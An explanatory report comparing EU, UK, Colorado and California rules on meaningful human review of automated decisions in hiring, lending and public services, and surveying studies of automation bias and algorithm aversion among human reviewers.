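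The European model has the advantage of making organisations justify automation in advance. In the UK, much depends on people noticing mistakes and challenging them. If a bank wrongly refuses 500 applicants and one in ten asks for a review, at most 50 of them will get their loans.

This argument is weaker in lending than it first appears. A European bank that can use the contract exception may also automate its decisions, and its applicants must also ask for a review, so the 450 are no better off in Frankfurt than in London. In lending, the gap between the two systems depends mostly on how strictly courts interpret "necessary", and the Omnibus recital would narrow it further.

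The difference is much larger for public bodies. A benefits agency in the EU would have no contract with the man who lost his housing benefit because he had waited with a sick neighbour, and he could hardly consent freely when he needs the money for rent. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects his interests, and someone has to propose that law and defend it in public. A British agency can generally rely on its existing power to run the benefit if it offers the safeguards and doesn't use special category data.

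Ministers also have more influence over the British rule. Article 22D lets them specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful and which effects count as significant. They can use this power to keep up with new technology and close loopholes. But Parliament can only accept or reject these regulations, not amend them, so a government that wanted to automate more of its own decisions would find it easier to relax the rule than in the EU, where the European Parliament and the Council must both agree to change Article 22.

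## How do laws tell a real human review from a signature?

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement both stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. This standard, called meaningful human involvement, separates a real human decision or review from a token approval. A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer spent an hour on the file or four seconds, and no regulator can inspect what she was thinking. The legal tests therefore depend on whether she had the authority to disagree, how much time she had, what she knew about the subject, whether she looked at anything besides the machine's output, and whether she ever departed from it.

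A legal test for human involvement can determine whether a person or a machine made the original decision. Companies want to pass this test because they then don't have to give notices or hear appeals. A test can also determine whether a company that owes someone a review has actually carried one out. Colorado, which has the most detailed rules so far, uses a separate test for each purpose.

### What the tests measure

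Under the 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a human review counts as real only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The British statute is vaguer because it mentions only the extent of profiling.

California's test is part of its new privacy rules on automated decisions, which received final approval in September 2025 (PYMNTS, *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs*, 2025). The rules apply from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's law takes effect. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) compares the two. Colorado's statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), defines a proper review. Rules that the state's attorney general adopted in November 2026 set out the evidence an employer can use to show that a person really made the original decision. Staney's *Human in the Loop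 Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes these rules at length.

| | California: did a person decide? | Colorado: did a person decide? | Colorado: was the later review real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To make or change the decision | To conduct her own review | To approve, modify or override |
| Time | Not mentioned | The time reasonably necessary | Not mentioned in the statute |
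| Expertise | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Knows the subject matter | Has training and understands the output's limits |
| Other information | Analyzes whatever else is relevant | Reviews substantial information besides the output | Considers the available primary evidence |
| Disagreement | Not mentioned | A decision that departed from the output counts as evidence | Must not default to the output |

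Authority is the easiest of these to prove and probably the least informative. The loan officer with 90 seconds per file had full authority to refuse to sign. Time is harder to fake because software usually logs when somebody opened and closed a file. The time spent on a file also limits everything else the reviewer could have done.

A reviewer's record of overrides is the most tempting measure of real review and the hardest to interpret. Suppose a hiring tool gets 50 applications in 1,000 wrong. A recruiter who spots half of those errors will override it about 25 times, so if she never has, she almost certainly isn't checking. But if the tool gets only one application wrong, a lack of overrides is very weak evidence. A regulator therefore needs to know the tool's error rate to conclude much from the overrides, and the employer may not know it either. The measure is also easy to game. A manager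 who wants to look independent can reject one recommendation a week at random, which would make his decisions slightly worse.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed its first law on AI decisions in 2024 but never put it into practice. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services.

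The law applies only if an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law doesn't cover a tool that only summarizes or translates documents for a human reader.

A rejected applicant has no way to know whether the outcome would have been different without the score. The statute lets the attorney general address this through presumptions. The August draft of the rules offered two versions, and companies would find the second easier to rebut, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. The attorney general's office chose the second version in October.

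Under its adopted rules, Colorado presumes that a system's output materially influenced a decision if the system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with the kinds of evidence in the table's middle column.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because he saw the score while deciding, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. He can't rebut it if he hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

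Under this law, an employer that rebuts the presumption doesn't owe the applicant an explanation or a second look, but the employer has to produce the evidence. This seems fair, because the employer has the interview notes and login times, while the applicant has only a rejection email. Producing it will also be a lot of work. In 20 years of recruiting, Staney can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although companies did track how fast they decided.

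The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argue that the presumption in the October draft confused correlation with causation. The draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it, so the presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool.

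Crenshaw is right that agreement proves little. If a recruiter and a tool independently reject 80% of applicants at random, they will agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The adopted wording that Staney quotes applies based on whether the employer saw the score, so agreement isn't a reason for suspicion. But it covers more decisions, including some that went against the tool.

The wording also gives employers a sensible way to avoid the presumption. A recruiter could read the applications and record her choice before the software shows her any scores. As long as the software hasn't already filtered the list, she will have decided without its influence. The employer can then use the scores to look for good candidates she missed, but if she reconsiders someone because of a score, the presumption would probably apply to that second decision.

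The Chamber also wants Colorado to exempt tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as a minimum income for a loan. British guidance treats very simple rules similarly. The exemption would be reasonable for a rule like "applicants must hold a nursing licence", which anyone can read and dispute, but much less so for a cutoff applied to a machine's prediction, like the bank's 8%.

### The review after a rejection

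If the presumption stands, the employer must, within 30 days, send a rejected applicant a plain-language disclosure that explains what part the software played. If she asks for more information, the employer must provide it within 15 days. If she asks for a human review, the employer has ten days to confirm her request and 45 days to finish the review.

She can also correct factual errors in her data, but the statute excludes predictions and scores from this right. If the software gave her 58 out of 100 because it had the wrong dates for her last job, she can correct the dates but can't demand a new score. The reviewer has to work out what the correct dates mean for her application.

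The adopted rules provide that AI "may not assist" in the review. The obvious reason is to stop employers from checking one model with another, which could repeat the same mistake. A reviewer who has to read the application herself is also more likely to notice something the first system missed. But the ban prevents her from using a language model even when it would help the applicant, for example by finding the discrepancy between the dates on a CV and those in a database. It also doesn't address the first system's influence, since the reviewer needs to know its output to reconsider the decision. How much seeing a score sways people is an empirical question.

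The reviewer's independence from the first decision-maker also matters. Colorado's August draft regulations required an independent reviewer where feasible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. In a small firm, the only person who understands the job may be the manager who rejected the applicant, and that manager has an obvious reason to uphold the rejection.

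The largest gap is probably that the statute guarantees human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and doesn't define the phrase. Suppose an employer rejects 580 people for one job, a tenth of them ask for a review, and each review takes 45 minutes. The reviews would take about 43 hours, more than a week of someone's time, and the employer might well call this unreasonable. If it does, people will be least likely to get a review when a machine has rejected the most applicants, which is also when a flaw in the machine would do the most harm.

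MultiState reports that under the August draft, the presumption favoured a review when someone suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. That would help a family that lost its housing, but most rejected job applicants would still have to argue about cost.

### Cost, scope and enforcement

Businesses complain mainly about the timetable and the reach of the law. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, argues that companies can't responsibly build the capacity to review decisions in a few weeks, and asks for a delay in enforcement of nine to twelve months after the final rules. Crenshaw wants twelve months and points out that the attorney general's office hasn't published an estimate of compliance costs. Both have a decent case, since the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November for a law that takes effect on 1 January. But the legislature had already defined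 a proper review in May, so employers could have started training reviewers then.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objects that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" threshold is far lower than California's, which requires the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It wants Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the law if a human retains full authority over the decision. This presumption would bring back the weakest of the tests, because an employer can give a recruiter full formal authority without giving her any time to use it.

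The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for the rules to be stronger, and EPIC's counsel testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

Such groups have good reason to worry about enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to disclose and review, so an applicant can't sue an employer for ignoring her request, though she can still sue for discrimination under existing law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking it to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, half of which falls before the law takes effect, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post. With so little staff time, the office will have to rely on complaints. It could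 still achieve a lot with one well-chosen case, because the rules require employers to have evidence ready.

For now it can't bring even that case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier version of the law. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general had also adopted new rules, but they were not yet final in early December. Even without the lawsuit, his office planned to concentrate at first on what it called "egregious and intentional violations".

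### Corroboration before dismissal

California has a separate rule for existing workers. Under SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026, an employer must corroborate an automated system's output with other information before relying on it to dismiss or discipline a worker.

This tests the evidence more than the reviewer. Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for 50 minutes. His manager checks the maintenance log and finds that the conveyor belt had broken down, so there is no case against him. If she had instead looked at a productivity chart based on the same scanner data, she would have had no independent evidence. An outsider can check from the file which evidence the manager used, without guessing how hard she thought about it.

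Corroboration also has a weakness, because people tend to find what they look for. A worker who has worked 200 shifts will have been late for a few, and a manager who has already decided to dismiss him can cite those. The rule works better if the manager has to corroborate the specific allegation.

Courts in Amsterdam have dealt with the same problem under the GDPR. Uber had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It said that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost access to the app. The district court accepted in 2021 that this was human involvement, but the court of appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part in the decision was much more than symbolic. Requiring two employees to agree didn't help Uber without evidence of what they had done. Colorado's presumption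 has much the same effect, except that employers know in advance what sort of evidence they will need.

### One applicant in two states

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a payroll job along with 599 other people. Software scores how well each application fits the job. A recruiter spends about three minutes reading each of the 60 highest-scoring applications and invites 20 people to interview. The woman left her last payroll job in 2025, but the software misread her CV and recorded 2021. She scores 58 and ranks 210th, so the recruiter never opens her application.

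In Colorado the employer will struggle to rebut the presumption, because the software decided who got into the top 60, even if the recruiter then read those 60 carefully. The woman should therefore hear within 30 days that software played a part in her rejection. She asks for the details, notices the wrong date, corrects it and requests a review. If the employer accepts that a review is commercially reasonable, someone with the right training has to read her CV without help from AI.

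If the employer takes all the time it is allowed, she gets her answer about 90 days after the rejection, even if she sends each request immediately. The employer may have filled the job by then, and the statute doesn't require it to keep the vacancy open. The review may still help her if the employer has another opening. The employer also learns that its software misreads dates, which could matter to many other applicants.

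If she had applied for the same job in California, the state's privacy rules would cover the employer only if it had revenue above roughly $28 million a year, handled the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earned more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such size limit.

If the employer is large enough, the rules probably apply to her rejection, because nobody looked at her application. The employer must then tell her about the software before using it, and she can ask afterwards how it processed her data. Normally the employer would also have to let her opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with the power to overturn it. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The employer's software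 seems to fit, unless it misreads dates so often that it doesn't work for that purpose. The employer would find the exception harder to claim if the software also predicted how long she would stay with the company.

In California, she might therefore find out about the wrong date and still have no right to make anyone reconsider. SB 947 doesn't help her either, because nobody has dismissed or disciplined her.

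The two states differ even more if the recruiter properly reads all 600 applications alongside their scores. California's rules on automated decisions then don't apply, because a person who understood the score and had the authority to ignore it made the decision. Colorado would still presume that the score influenced her, and the employer would have to show that she had enough time. Reading 600 applications at three minutes each would take 30 hours, so the employer would struggle to persuade anyone that she read them all if her calendar shows only one afternoon for the work.

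## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Colorado's rules test whether a reviewer had the authority, time and knowledge to disagree with a machine, but not whether she disagrees in the right cases. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policy documents from around the world with the research on how people use algorithmic advice. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 does. Fourteen required that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

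Green found that people can't reliably do what human oversight policies require of them. He also found that these policies make flawed tools look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have fixed or abandoned. He therefore wants governments to rely on institutional oversight instead.

The second finding depends on the first, and some recent field studies report better results for human reviewers than the research Green had. The results vary so much partly because reviewers can make two opposite mistakes, accepting a wrong output or overturning a right one. A loan officer who refuses a reliable borrower because of the software's 9% estimate makes the first mistake. If he lends to a charming applicant whom the software had rightly rated as risky, he makes the second. Telling him to trust the software less may prevent some mistakes of the first kind but will probably cause more of the second.

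### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence against it. Green cites London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people would correct a racially biased hiring system in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 575 people online in the United States and got usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

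Participants did the first round alone. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral in one, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third. A severely biased system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Since participants had to pick three people, they always favoured one group, and the researchers measured how often that group was the White applicants.

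For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants without an AI system favoured the White applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system was severely biased towards White applicants and fell to 9% when it was severely biased against them. For low-status jobs, participants sided with a severely biased system about 85% of the time. When the bias was moderate, their choices closely matched the system's rates. Participants who thought the advice was poor still followed it in some conditions.

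These results are less damning than they look, because participants had little chance of noticing a pattern. The four applicants were equally qualified, so any single recommendation was defensible, and each participant saw only one severely biased round. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time has the same problem, so the experiment is good evidence that reviewing single cases won't remove a bias that is visible only across many cases. It is weaker evidence about whether people accept advice they have good reason to doubt.

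Mammograms are a better test of that, because reviewers can check the advice against the image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

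Other medical experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they had been without advice. In a study of 40 clinicians who looked for knee ligament injuries on MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall, because the AI may have prevented more errors than it caused.

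Some mistakes are also much easier to catch than others. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when an AI system flagged something harmless, a second radiologist corrected 63% of the errors about large calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny ones and only 21% of those about benign masses. A single figure for how well someone reviews an AI system can therefore be misleading, because it depends on which errors the system makes.

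### Overturning right advice

The European Commission's researchers found a very different pattern among people who hire and lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received money in a game and decided how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.

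The researchers then trained AI systems to predict how well the applicants had done. The "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" ones used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

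The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Instead, they earned no more than the professionals who had no AI.

But this independence didn't prevent discrimination. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. They showed no gender preference with the fair system and favoured men with the generic one. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. A system can evidently change the overall outcome while changing few individual choices, if it consistently favours the same group.

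Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and that they overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The first conclusion fits the low earnings well. The second is less convincing, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with it. It seems more likely that they chose much as they would have without it.

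It's unclear why online participants followed a system up to 90% of the time while professionals barely followed one, but several differences between the studies could each explain much of the gap. The professionals had money at stake and had just written down what they wanted in an applicant. They also compared people who really differed, whereas the résumé experiment used equally qualified applicants, so the AI's advice could serve as a tie-breaker. The two teams also measured agreement differently.

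Older experiments had already found that people fail to make full use of good advice. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's prediction did better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI advice in courts. The advice also had different effects on high-risk Black and White defendants.

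A 2024 trial with 50 physicians had a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a doctor who makes as little use of one today probably misses a larger gain in accuracy.

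Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### When review removes more mistakes than it adds

A simple formula shows how the two kinds of failure trade off. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and a share *e* of them are wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She corrects a share *d* of the wrong ones, but she also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The mistakes she misses are *e*(1 − *d*) of all decisions, and the mistakes she adds are (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after her review is therefore:

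*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The error rate after review is lower than *e* only if *ed*, the share of decisions the reviewer rightly overrides, is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, the share she wrongly overrides. Review therefore reduces mistakes only if more than half of her overrides are right.

Suppose a loan officer corrects 40% of the machine's mistakes and overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the machine gets 10% of decisions wrong, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. She corrects 40 of them and adds 18, so her review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. If her bank buys a machine that gets only 2% wrong, it makes 20 mistakes. She corrects eight and adds almost 20, so her review raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.2%.

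| Machine's error rate | Mistakes per 1,000 before review | Corrected | Added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 4.8% | 48 | 19 | 19 | 4.8% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 3.2% |

She is equally careful with both machines, but she does more harm than good with the better one because it gives her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly change. Her review does as much harm as good when the machine's error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 4.8%.

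If she overrides at random, she overturns right and wrong decisions at the same rate, so *d* equals *f*. Her review then helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. Angelova and colleagues, who found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm, also found that nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Compared with an algorithm that released as many people, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

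The formula rests on several assumptions:

- There are only two possible decisions, so overturning a wrong one always produces a right one. A radiologist who rejects a wrong grade can still choose another wrong grade.
- Someone can eventually tell which decision was right. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that university admissions have no such answer key, because experts can reasonably disagree about who deserves a place.
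- The reviewer's *d* and *f* stay the same when the machine improves. In reality she might trust a better machine more, which would lower both. A better machine may also have stopped making the obvious mistakes and left her only the subtle ones, which would lower *d* without lowering *f*.
- All mistakes are equally bad.

The last assumption matters a lot in cancer screening, because very few people would accept a missed cancer to spare one woman an unnecessary appointment. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers an AI system that would clear 85,220 mammograms without a radiologist's review. These included 223 cancers. Radiologists who had read the same mammograms in ordinary practice had caught 141 of them, so *d* was 63%. If a missed cancer and a needless recall counted equally, the radiologists' reading would do more harm than good if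 they also recalled more than 141 healthy women from this group for further tests. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, that threshold rises to 7,050 women.

AI would also free some of the radiologists' attention. Of the cancers the system kept for human review, radiologists had missed 66 in ordinary practice. If they had caught half of these with more time or a warning from the system, the net loss from automation would have been 108 cancers instead of 141. On these figures, letting the system clear so many mammograms alone would still have been a mistake.

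### Judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge decides whether someone who has been arrested can go home on a signature or must first deposit cash. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw a risk score based on the person's age and criminal record, along with a recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75.5% after seeing it, but the advice didn't make the judge more accurate.

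The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. So the judge was right more often than not when overriding it.

This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who also studied bail decisions, but the two studies measure performance differently. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so a judge doesn't score better just by being more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues count the tool's excessive strictness as error. The tools and judges also differed. A court deciding whether its own judges should override its tool can't safely rely on either result.

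In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. They used the algorithm's data much as the other judges did, but made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more of the other defendants who were low-risk. The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

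Advice can change judges' decisions without giving them new information, as it did in Kentucky. *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023) reports that the state's bail judges saw risk scores but no recommendations until June 2011, when they began to get recommendations for defendants whose scores were below a cutoff. Albright found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her explanation is that judges risk less blame for a released defendant's crime if the tool recommended release. If she is right, some apparent automation bias is self-protection, and reminding judges to think for themselves won't do much to reduce it.

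Stevenson's 2018 study of the same reform found that it raised the overall release rate only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. The two findings are compatible because marginal cases are only some of the cases a judge hears.

Virginia's judges also used their sentencing tool less over time. They were lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk, which *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) counts as a case of discretion limiting both the harms and the benefits of a tool. But the judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that no good evidence so far shows judges relying too heavily on algorithms. That is a fair summary for judges, but they have high status and are used to making up their own minds, so it would be risky to assume the same of a junior clerk with a queue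 of cases to clear.

### Lenders, caseworkers and radiologists

Lending is a hard test for human review because algorithms are good at underwriting. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. This raises doubts about banks automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to a person. However, the experiment compared human and algorithmic underwriting and did not test how well people review an algorithm's decisions.

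The machine's advantage can also disappear. Khoei (2025) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, automated underwriting of car loans got substantially worse relative to human underwriting. In the formula, *e* could jump from 2% to 10%, and the loan officer who had been adding mistakes would start to remove them. A bank may therefore want to keep reviewers as insurance, even if they slightly worsen its decisions in normal years. It would have to pay them to keep reviewing loans in those years so that they stay in practice.

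Several studies of lending and investment have found that people helped, or at least did no harm:

- LendingClub, an American online lender, chose some borrowers at random for human verification. The reviewers raised interest rates, and *Second Opinions* finds that their adjustments predicted defaults better than the AI's prediction alone. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, but the study attributes the result to better screening.
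- In a field experiment that Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when their employer encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.
- At a large European savings bank, bankers had the final say over AI-generated investment advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that, contrary to a common worry, they didn't override it inefficiently.

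One small-business lender let AI make all its decisions from 2021 and brought its loan officers back in mid-2023. *The value of Man in AI and Man* says the lender brought them back partly to reach clients for whom "soft" information, which doesn't fit in a form, may matter more.

The most encouraging trials come from child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly gave staff an algorithm's assessment in a trial with 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency put fewer Black children under surveillance. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score directed more help to the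 children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

These are large benefits, but both trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, so they show only that the score improved human decisions. Testing whether staff also improved on the score would require comparing staff who had it with the algorithm deciding alone, which no agency is likely to allow.

Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied a child-welfare tool that had shown staff some wrong scores because of a glitch. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were wrong. Their decisions also produced much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the tool would have produced alone. They probably managed this because they had other information about the families, such as what the caller had said.

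In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram, and a further review settles any disagreement. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study with 22 readers, replaced the second radiologist with AI and had people settle disagreements. Within a margin set in advance, this was no worse than using two radiologists at finding cancers or clearing healthy women. Most readers said they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 of the 21 who answered a survey said it flagged too many calcium deposits. These readers had a fairly specific idea of where the AI went wrong, which the participants in the résumé experiment had no way to get.

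In most of the cases where people helped, they had information the machine lacked. The LendingClub reviewers had verified the borrower's details, and the best bail judges had noticed a defendant's mental illness. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had only the information given to the AI, so they had little to add. This pattern suggests that extra information matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

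### What laboratory tasks show about trained staff

In a laboratory, researchers know which advice is wrong because they planted it, and they can give the same case to one person with advice and to another without. This is harder to do in court, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Experiments are therefore the best evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes people wouldn't otherwise have made.

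Laboratory experiments do not reliably predict how often reviewers miss the machine's mistakes at work, and their figures could be too high or too low. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues got wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases. If a real product failed that often, a hospital would soon notice and its radiologists would stop trusting it. But a radiologist who sees only one wrong suggestion in 200 may be less alert when it comes.

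Laboratory tasks also leave out most of what reviewers deal with. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants usually get a short, tidy list of relevant facts, while a judge gets police reports, victims' statements and a defendant who may look nervous. The extra information gives the judge more chances to spot something important, but also to be distracted. Online participants also don't have to explain to a manager why they rejected a sound recommendation.

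Some of the experiments tested professionals, so their results shouldn't be dismissed on the grounds that professionals would do better. The Commission's participants worked in hiring and banking, and 55% of them often used decision-support software. Dratsch and colleagues tested practising radiologists. Training seems to help in some settings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that better-trained doctors were much less prone to automation bias, although the sample was small and the doctors read written descriptions instead of images. Green cites older research in which training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

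The biggest gap in the evidence is probably how people's use of a tool changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of how people change as they get used to a tool. A nurse who takes every alert seriously in her first week may ignore most of them by her third month. If a tool breaks down, a doctor who has relied on it for years may do worse than before they had it.

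This can distort even a well-run field trial. In Dane County, the same court handled cases with and without the score. If seeing the score in some cases changed how the judge thought about the others, the cases without a score were no longer a clean comparison, and the trial could have missed a real effect of the advice. Wang and Baiocchi report that the researchers looked for this spillover and found none, but that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

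## What must be in place for a person to oversee a system effectively?

In most of the studies where reviewers improved on a machine, they had information it lacked. That information is of little use to a reviewer who has 30 seconds per case or whose manager discourages overrides. Newer EU laws therefore try to regulate the conditions reviewers work under. The broadest is the AI Act of 2024, which has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control.

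### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the Act deals with the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

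- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the loan example, the software company would have to make the 9% score understandable and let the officer override it. The bank would have to choose an officer who understands lending and train her. Neither article specifies how much time she must have for each file.

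For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose the software mistakes a passer-by for a wanted man, and each officer would confirm such a match 30% of the time. If they judge independently, both will confirm it only 9% of the time. If the second officer knows what the first decided, or if the same high match score sways them both, the figure could be much closer to 30%. Requiring a second confirmation also loses some correct matches. If each officer independently confirms 90% of those, both will confirm only 81%.

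EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. For example, a second officer may not be available when the police are looking for an armed man. But these are also the uses where the check matters most, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

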